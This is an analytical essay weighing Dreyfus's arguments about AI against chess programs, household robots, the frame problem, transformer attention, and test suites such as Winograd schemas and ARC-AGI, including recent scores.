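IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them on some 8,000 features chosen by its designers. It also held records of 700,000 grandmaster games. As Martin and Williams explain, the machine checked whether the position on the board had come up in any of these games. If it had, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen with good results, and sometimes it played such a move without any search. (Brey describes the store as a database of Kasparov's own games, but Martin and Williams draw on accounts by two of the machine's builders.)

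For Martin and Williams, this store of games is the method missing from Dreyfus's list. The grandmasters may have been unable to explain their moves, but the machine could use them anyway. Martin and Williams have found a real gap in Dreyfus's argument, but the store probably explains little of Deep Blue's victory. It was useful only while the game matched a recorded one, and games between strong players usually diverge from all recorded games well before anyone is winning. After that, Deep Blue had to search, which it could do because computers had become much faster, as Papert had suggested they might.

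AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, needed far less searching. It learned chess in nine hours by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its learned judgment of positions more than made up for examining a thousand times fewer of them, though it still examined far more than any person could.

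In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the search. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate how likely each legal move in each position was to lead to a win, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal option, perhaps 30 times, and plays the one with the highest score. It never explicitly works through the opponent's replies. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level.

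This is very close to Dreyfus's picture of an expert. The program's skill comes from a huge number of particular cases, not from rules someone wrote down, and the program goes straight from the position to a judgment of each move. It also considers fewer possibilities than Simon's team estimated for a person. In chess, at least, a machine can have something that works like a master's intuition without having a body and, as far as anyone can tell, without caring whether it wins.

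Stockfish searched to produce the training estimates, so the counting out still happened, only at an earlier stage. A defender of Dreyfus could object on these grounds, but human masters also learn from hours of slow analysis, their own and other people's, and Dreyfus did not think this made their intuition less real.

The program's rating against other programs was only 2299. When it is winning easily, many moves have a predicted chance of success close to 100%, and it can keep choosing among them without finishing the game. People tend to resign at that point, but programs play on. The researchers reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. The network's training target barely distinguished a win in five moves from a win in fifty, which is a simpler explanation for the problem than a lack of desire to win.

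A network that plays without search may still look ahead internally. Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, without its usual search. In a set of difficult positions, they used a probe to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they interfered with the activity linked to that future move, the network chose worse current moves. So a judgment that looks immediate from outside can involve some looking ahead, and Dreyfus was too quick to dismiss the idea that people do this unconsciously.

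### Neural networks and the body

Dreyfus argued in 1965 that major progress on language and other everyday skills would require a completely different kind of machine from the digital computer. Language models run on digital computers, so that prediction has failed. He could reply that a network simulated on a digital computer does not apply hand-written rules about its subject, which is roughly the view he and his brother took in 1988. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim from digital computers in general to one way of programming them.

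The brothers welcomed neural networks because a network can do a task without a theory of it. They discussed one that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing anyone could name. The brothers thought that if such networks succeeded, philosophers would have to consider that people may also act in the everyday world without a theory of it.

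Their new worry was generalization. If you ask people what comes after 1, 2, 4, someone who sees doubling will say 8, and someone who sees the gaps growing by one will say 7. Both answers fit, and a network trained on examples always has many such options. Its designer can rule most of them out in advance, but then the common sense belongs to the designer. The brothers concluded that a network could learn to generalize as we do from its own experience only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured. It would also need goals picked up from a culture. (The philosopher John Haugeland put a similar weight on caring.)

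Brey found the claim about the body unclear. It might mean that intelligence is spread through the whole body, but people who are paralysed or lose limbs can still reason. It might instead mean that nobody can develop intelligence without a body. The second reading is more plausible for people, since children first count things they can handle and first talk about things they can see.

However, even the second version fails as a general law, because language models have learned to converse and do mathematics without bodies. In 2001 Brey could still support Dreyfus by pointing out that no program understood natural language well or answered open-ended questions about a text. Learned systems now routinely do both. Schuering and Schmid (2024) argue in *What Can Computers Do Now* that systems combining learned networks with symbolic techniques are coming closer to disproving Dreyfus's claims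 about what computers cannot do.

The brothers limited their claim to networks that learn from their own experience, as opposed to those whose trainers specify the associations they should make. A language model fits neither description well. It learns mostly from text written by people, so it can pick up much of their sense of what is appropriate without sharing the bodies, needs and culture that produced it. Dreyfus had overlooked something similar in chess, where records of experts' moves turned out to contain know-how that the experts could not state.

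AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, so it is closer to the case the Dreyfus brothers had in mind. It was less accurate at predicting professionals' moves, which fits their view that a machine without our background will not generalize exactly as we do. But its strength at Go shows that a machine can be very good at something without being humanlike.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A body should matter most for physical skill. Papert's memo begins with Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert called this a routine question for engineers. More than fifty years later, in 2024, a Google DeepMind robot played 29 matches against people and won 13, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

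Housework is a better test of the brothers' argument than ping-pong, because every home is different and nobody can list in advance what will be lying around. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Given camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model produces a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the arm movements for about the next second. The company trained it on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, plus data from other robots, and pictures and text from the web. The robot put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes.

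The robot did better in new homes as the researchers increased the number of training homes. With about 100, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. The researchers added only more varied experience, nothing like needs or emotions. At least for these chores, a lack of experience seems to explain the weakness of earlier robots better than a lack of human concerns.

In November 2025 the same company reported on a later model, π*0.6, that also learned from practice, using human corrections and a signal for success or failure. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much the robot got done in a given time and roughly halved its failures. Such a signal is a little like a stake in the outcome, but very different from the needs and vulnerability the brothers described.

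None of this is a general household worker. When the company 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, for delivery from 2026, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do by itself. Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Dreyfus expected machines to manage formal tasks long before everyday ones. He was right about housework, since a machine beat the world chess champion decades before one could reliably tidy a bedroom in an unfamiliar home.

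But he also classed language as an everyday skill, and machines learned to converse before they learned to do housework. The lack of a body and human needs doesn't explain this order well, because language models lack them too. The supply of examples explains it better, since developers could train language models on trillions of words but had only hundreds or thousands of hours of robot data. The brothers' view would regain support if robots with ample experience kept making mistakes that nobody who could get hurt would make, such as continuing to wipe the counter while a pan next to it was on fire.

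## The frame problem and the judgment of relevance

To philosophers, the frame problem is the difficulty of building a machine that notices the facts that matter and ignores the rest. A robot that keeps wiping the counter beside a burning pan has failed to do this. Philosophers took the name from a much narrower problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The two were trying to prove formally that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book.

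### Stating what does not change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules:

- After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red block is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the block ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving a block changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving a block doesn't change its colour and that painting a block doesn't move it. Logicians call these extra statements frame axioms.

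With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and the programmer needs a frame axiom for every pair in which the action does not affect the property. Two actions and two properties make four pairs. Two of those are real changes, which leaves two frame axioms. A household robot might have 100 actions and 1,000 properties to keep track of. If each action changes five properties (these numbers are invented), the programmer needs

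100 × 1,000 − 100 × 5 = 99,500 frame axioms

and each new action adds another 995.

Researchers wanted to replace these with one general rule, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't express this rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. But if we learn that the robot moved the block into a pot of paint, we should withdraw the conclusion that the block kept its colour. Logicians therefore developed systems that let a program withdraw conclusions, but these had surprising faults. In a well-known example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man. The rule applies equally to the man staying alive and the gun staying loaded, so the logic also allowed a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives.

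Raymond Reiter's solution, published in 1991, stays within classical logic and organizes the statements by property instead of by action. For the colour blue, the statement is that a block is blue after an action if and only if

- the action was painting it blue, or
- it was blue before, and the action was not painting it another colour.

A block changes colour only when it is painted, so moving the blue block to the garden leaves it blue. The household robot now needs 1,000 statements like this, one for each property, instead of 99,500 frame axioms.

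The Encyclopedia considers the logical problem more or less solved, which seems right. But Reiter's method works only if the programmer has thought of every way a block can change colour. If the programmer forgot about pots of paint, the robot will deduce that a block it has dropped into one has kept its colour.

Somebody also has to choose sensible properties, because the rule that most things stay the same is true only if we leave out contrived ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which every particle has whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe.

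### Dennett's robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

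R2D1 fails because it has to consider each fact to decide whether it is relevant. Dennett concluded that a robot needs a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects what to use without going through all of its knowledge. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have to find that number among all the others in time.

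One shortcut programmers had tried was to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett pointed out that such a robot could carry a plate of turkey to the table and still record the turkey as being in the kitchen. Marvin Minsky and others proposed giving machines a stock of stereotyped situations, with the normal features of each filled in. Dennett thought these machines would do well when events stayed close to a stereotype, but otherwise expected them to behave like insects that repeat a fixed routine whatever happens. On this account, they would fail at the unscripted novelty that common sense handles.

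### Why any fact might matter

Fodor argued that the difficulty comes from the nature of thought. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, he contrasts thinking with reflexes. If a close friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you. The reflex has no access to that belief. Perception is partly like this, since two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Thinking has no such barrier, so a chess player's next move can depend on the position, on what the opponent expects, and on whether the player is secretly trying to lose.

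Fodor thought that any belief may bear on any other, and that no one can identify the relevant ones in advance. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on how people think and form beliefs, and he suspected that this difficulty was the reason.

Rules for relevance have to account for the task, because relevance depends on it. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant change is that the shelf under the cup is now clear. So the program needs rules for recognizing which situation it is in, and then rules for choosing which features to use in recognizing it.

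Dreyfus argued that using rules to judge relevance leads to an endless regress. In *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, Crease (2019) retells Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse race. A program can consult the horse's age and the jockey's record, but on some days the result depends on the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood. A rule for spotting those days would need another rule for when to apply it. Dreyfus concluded that open-ended common sense is beyond any machine that works by following rules of this kind.

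In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker replies that Fodor confuses common sense with what scientists have achieved together over thousands of years. A scientific theory may eventually have to fit with evidence from anywhere, but nobody making tea considers everything they believe. This distinction leaves less to explain, but we still need to explain how people usually notice a burning pan.

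The regress argument shows at most that a system can't judge relevance by consulting an explicit rule at every stage. It doesn't show that no physical system can judge relevance, because people do, so there must be some way to stop the regress.

### How attention weighs context

Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, use a method called attention that has no explicit rules about relevance. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information to look for in the rest of the text, the key represents the kind of information the token contains, and the value is the information it passes on. Training determines how the network computes all three.

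To process a token, the network compares its query with the key of every earlier token (and its own). It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Finally, the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. Written for all tokens at once, with Q, K and V standing for the queries, keys and values, the calculation is

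Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

One sentence reads "On Tuesday the robot took the cup off the shelf before making tea", and a second version ends with "dusting" instead of "making tea". For simplicity, we look at three of the earlier words and use invented lists of four numbers, so √d is 2. If the query for "tea" is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the key for "cup" is (3, 1, 0, 0), the score is 2 × 3 ÷ 2 = 3. The query for "dusting" is (0, 2, 0, 0).

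| Earlier word | Key | Score for "tea" | Weight for "tea" | Score for "dusting" | Weight for "dusting" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.11 |
| shelf | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Tuesday | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

When the task changes from making tea to dusting, the weight moves from the cup to the shelf, although nobody wrote a rule connecting tea with cups. A large model does many of these calculations in parallel, each with its own learned way of comparing tokens. It does this in dozens of successive layers, so each layer's results affect the queries in the next.

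*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that attention lets current AI sidestep the frame problem, because a model can focus on plausible continuations instead of exploring every logical possibility. This argument holds for the problem of listing irrelevant facts. R2D1 had to list separately each fact it was going to ignore, whereas a transformer gives "Tuesday" a low weight in the same calculation that gives "cup" a high one.

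Dennett asked for a system that leaves most things unexamined, but attention computes a score for every earlier token, and softmax gives each one an attention weight above zero. This is practical only because each comparison takes so little computation. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs to compare, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. Attention also selects only from what is in the text. The general fact that things on a wagon move with it is stored in the network's weights, and researchers understand only partly how a network uses such knowledge at the right moment.

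The formula doesn't ensure that the weights are good. Training favours whatever helped on the training examples, which may mislead the model elsewhere. Since the weights must add up to 1, giving more weight to a distracting phrase leaves less for everything else.

### Testing models with irrelevant facts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) posed the frame problem as a request for directions. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that mimosa is blooming in the park, that trains are running late and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It has to say which facts affect the route to the library and suggest a route. It must then revise the plan because a path is closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

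Oka tested 13 models, five times each, and had GPT-4o mark the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine, all small open models, scored between 0 and 28.

As Oka acknowledges, the benchmark has only one scenario and one grader, and no people marked the answers. The grader, GPT-4o, also marked its own answers, although Oka hid the models' names. The marks may not be very reliable, because a compressed copy of one small model scored 19 while the original scored 28, even though Oka describes the content of their answers as superficially identical.

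A more serious problem is that the prompt lists the facts and states that some can be ignored. Dennett's robots had to find the important fact among everything they knew, which is the hardest part. There is also no map, so nobody can check whether a suggested route goes past the collapsing building. The results show that the larger models could sort a short list sensibly, but this falls far short of showing that they have solved the frame problem.

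Arithmetic problems have the advantage of a definite right answer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced the accuracy of the models in the study by up to 65%.

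That experiment could not tell whether the models misjudged the remark or were simply thrown off by a longer question with an extra number in it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing three kinds of added clause:

- A plain descriptive clause with no number made no measurable difference.
- A descriptive clause with a number in it lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning and 7 when they did not.
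- A clause with the same number that seemed to bear on the calculation lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both cases.

So the extra length did no harm, and much of the loss came from how the models interpreted the clause. They may have interpreted it that way because school problems seldom mention a quantity that doesn't matter, so a model trained on them will have learned that using every number usually works. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the small kiwis too. Without people's scores on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the weakness is specific to machines.

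Training models to reason before they answer helps, but it does not remove the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on problems in Bangla, and one small model without this training fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set when the problems included distractions. Models trained to reason did much better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the accuracy of two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, fell by about 20% when the problems contained two irrelevant details. Both models are now out of date, and Bangla is much scarcer than English in training text, so these figures probably overstate the weakness of the best current models.

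### Relevance in long tasks

Distraction should matter more for agents, whose context fills up with old search results, error messages and abandoned plans. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason are easily distracted by irrelevant material in their context. The paper also introduces training examples that mix questions with stray documents, unrelated chats and passages that only look helpful. This approach treats ignoring distractions as a skill that a model can learn from practice.

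The machine proofs of 2026 show how far models can already get in judging relevance. Fodor thought the purest case of this problem was thinking by analogy, which connects subjects that seem unrelated. OpenAI's model settled a question about points in the plane by using infinite towers of number fields, though nobody had told it that this part of algebra was relevant. Experts had either not considered the connection or not followed it up.

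Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far longer than necessary, but it still worked, partly because the Lean checker rejects any invalid step. Dennett thought people also plan rather carelessly and rely on frequent checks of their progress. Agents that run their code and read the error messages do something similar. A robot in a kitchen has fewer chances to correct itself, because it may not learn that the pan was relevant until the curtains catch fire.

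The frame problem has largely failed as a forecast of performance on text. Models typically err by acting quickly on a fact that doesn't matter or overlooking one that does. This is closer to R1's mistake than to that of R2D1, which was still sorting irrelevant facts when time ran out. People make such mistakes too, and models have made them less often as training has improved. The question is still open for robots, which can tidy homes they have never seen but have not shown that they can cope with most of what might go wrong there.

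### Relevance without anything at stake

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention can pick out relevant features without a regress of rules, but objects that a transformer only calculates relevance, as closeness between lists of numbers, and that nothing is ever at stake for it. The objection draws on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who most influenced Dreyfus. Heidegger held that things matter to people because their time is limited and they care how their lives turn out.

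Shakeri's best evidence comes from patients with damage to the front of the brain who, according to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, deliberate endlessly because nothing seems to matter to them. They sound much like R2D1. If the description is accurate, caring about things is part of how people decide when to stop thinking. But it doesn't follow that every system needs to care in order to stop. Shakeri grants that a learned estimate of value can narrow a machine's options as emotion narrows ours, and objects only that the machine has no real stakes.

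Shakeri also believes that the lack of care explains some failures. A hospital program set to reduce costs may turn away expensive patients, and it can't consider whether it should be reducing costs at all. That is true of a program that only ranks patients, but a current language model asked to design such a program will often raise this concern. Shakeri could answer that the model is only repeating what people have written, but then we can no longer use the objection to predict what a model will fail to do. Shakeri comes close to accepting this, describing the argument as a diagnosis of what kind of thing these systems are, not as a rival to technical explanations of their errors. Whether competent behaviour ever requires caring is a separate question.

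Dreyfus was right about machines that rely on written rules of relevance. Nobody has managed to write such rules for everyday life, and he gave a good reason why. But a transformer also follows rules, since every step of its calculation is arithmetic that a programmer specified. Those rules are about adding and multiplying numbers and don't mention cups or bombs. If he meant that no machine running on rules of any sort could have open-ended common sense, the performance of language models is strong evidence against him.

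Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Language models are non-magical, and they have this sensitivity to a considerable degree. Wheeler's problem remains, because the engineers who built them could not explain how the models select what to use from everything they have learned. But researchers can now study the problem by experiment, for instance by changing one of a model's attention weights and checking whether its output still takes the bomb into account.

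## Winograd schemas and ARC, two tests meant to require understanding

Models may have subtracted the small kiwis because they had learned from school arithmetic to use every number. Such habits can also give the right answers and let a model pass a test. Some researchers have therefore tried to design tests that a machine could pass only with understanding, not through habit. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses pronouns, and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, uses coloured grids.

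### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the pronoun test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as a replacement for Turing's imitation game, in which a program can avoid questions by joking or changing the subject. Their questions have one right answer, and anyone can mark them. One question is what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People say at once that it is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

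A pair of sentences like this is a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in 1972. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. If a program chose whichever noun turns up more often near the adjective, it would probably answer "suitcase" for both sentences, because people probably write about suitcases more often than trophies, whether big or small. It would then be right half the time, the same as guessing. Always choosing the nearer noun would do no better, because any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

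Some clues do depend on the changed word, and the authors tried to remove these by hand. They rejected a schema about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. In another schema, they replaced a racing car with a delivery truck because "racing car" is too strongly associated with "fast".

They concluded that a good schema was "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would probably not help a machine much unless someone had posted the answers on the web. This applied the necessity claim to a very small task. To beat guessing, the machine would have to work out what was going on, in this case that things don't fit when the object is too big or the container too small.

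### From guessing to human scores

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016, and nobody won a prize. Schemas are hard to write, so the organizers began with 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from books. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems got 58% right and that the others did no better than chance.

Language models then improved quickly. A simple way to test a model is to replace "it" with each noun in turn and see which version the model assigns a higher probability. Most of the successful systems also had extra training on similar questions.

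When models had nearly matched human scores on the original schemas, another group built a larger and harder set, *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used a program to remove those whose answers could be guessed from patterns in a language model's internal activity. The best model got 79.1% of the remaining questions right, while people got 94.0%. The researchers estimated that models of that time would need more than 118,000 training examples to match people, but by 2021 a model had reached 91.3%.

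| System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules and web searches, 2018 | 57% | – |
| BERT with extra training, May 2019 | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, November 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 without extra training, 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN, 2021 | – | 91.3% |
| People | about 92% | 94% |

*WinoWhat* (2025) gives a later figure of 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4, which saw only a few sample questions first.

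### Leaked cues

Some Winograd schemas still contained cues that their writers had tried to remove. Kocijan and colleagues describe a check of the 273 standard sentences in which people found 37 that could be answered using simple word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so a program can choose the roof without considering what happened.

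These 37 sentences can't explain most of the improvement. A program that got all of them right and guessed the other 236 would average

(37 + 118) ÷ 273 = 57%

which is about what the system of hand-written rules scored in 2018. RoBERTa got about 246 right. Even if that included all 37 easy ones, it answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

*Back to Square One* (2021) attributes the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to lax scoring, cues that remained after filtering, and knowledge picked up from the training text. Scores fell significantly when the researchers corrected for these. A model can get one half of a pair right for a reason that would make it get the other half wrong. Giving credit only for complete pairs lowers the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%. The schemas could also have ended up in training text, because the challenge's creators had put them on the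 web.

WinoGrande had worse flaws. One question says that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", so the sentence itself gives the answer. The automatic filter for hidden cues also often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving more than half of the remaining questions without a partner. This weakened the main safeguard of the original design, because an unpaired question has no protection against clues that don't depend on the changed word.

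### The authors' later verdict

Davis and Morgenstern, but not Levesque, helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper accepts that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but concludes that it was not an adequate test of common sense. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" means, and Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors had assumed that a machine would have to do the same, which they now call a mistake.

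In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to warn Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably beat the test. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

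The high scores alone don't support this verdict, since models that had picked up some common sense would also score high. But the verdict also rested on other evidence. Models of the time gave nonsensical answers to other everyday questions, and models that got a schema right often could not pick out the correct explanation. This was a reasonable case against the models of 2019 to 2022, especially those trained specifically on pronouns. It is weak evidence about current models, which readily explain why a trophy won't fit into a suitcase.

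Levesque and colleagues predicted that a large body of text would not help much, and they were wrong. They were thinking of counts, such as how many web pages contain a phrase, and their design does defeat simple counts. But a network trained to predict text can learn more than that, including how "too small" is used after "doesn't fit in". We can't decide from pronoun scores whether to call what it has learned common sense, because that depends on its internal models.

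### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that a test of any single skill would have this kind of weakness. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the result shows how much they spent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks it has not met before. His formula is long, but its main idea is roughly

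intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond the practice ones. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games against itself to overtake the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Someone who started with no more knowledge and reached the same strength in 10,000 games would be equally skilled but much more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

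Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the task. No general method can calculate those lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them. It implies that a test should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, allow little practice on each, and state what prior knowledge it assumes.

### A grid puzzle

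ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, was Chollet's attempt at such a test. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. Here is an invented version with a single row of seven cells, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

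| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | R · · · B · · | · · · R B · · |
| Example 2 | · B · · · · R | · B R · · · · |
| Test | · · R · · · B | ? |

Several rules fit the first example. Red might move three cells to the right, go to the middle of the row, or go to the cell just left of blue. In the second example, red moves four cells to the left and stops on blue's right, so all three rules fail. Both examples fit a rule in which red slides towards blue until they touch, which gives · · · · · R B.

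Real ARC puzzles are harder. The grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, and the solver has three tries to produce an answer grid with the right size and every cell correct. The rules draw on ideas that babies seem to be born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that one group can be larger than another. The puzzles require no language. There were 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 secret.

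He wrote that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Ordinary language models did badly on the ARC puzzles for years, and GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that now runs the tests, says the benchmark showed precisely when reasoning systems arrived. That seems fair, because the puzzles separated two kinds of model whose results were much more alike on tests of knowledge.

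But Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that reached that score after he trained it from scratch for an hour and a half. It had read no text and learned only from the puzzles, including the examples in the ones it was about to attempt. Few people would say that such a network understands much, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of understanding. The same network solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize released in March 2025.

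The best competition entry that year solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles, at about 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to solve 75% of the public puzzles. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) puts that score well above the human level. ARC Prize announced its 2026 competition results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the most powerful commercial models.

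Frieder (2026) explains how one strong entry works in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Several copies of an open language model each write a program that might turn the first grids into the second, run it on the examples, and revise it if it fails. Another copy then inspects the solutions and corrects the final answers. For the red and blue puzzle, a program that moved red three cells to the right would pass the first example but fail the second, so the model would try again.

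Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a solver might search for programs in this way, but he expected that someone would first need to write a special programming language with ideas such as "object" and "contact" built in. He considered this critical to progress. Frieder's system has an existing language model write the programs instead.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. People can finish all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level compared with people playing for the first time, so a model can finish a level and still lose points for wasted moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*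 that the best early scores on the non-public games were 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. It attributed much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's harness kept a record of recent actions and short notes but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its older history was summarized.

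ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of memory. The September scores below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, and the December scores come from Faisal.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Model keeps only its notes | Model also keeps its reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
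| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

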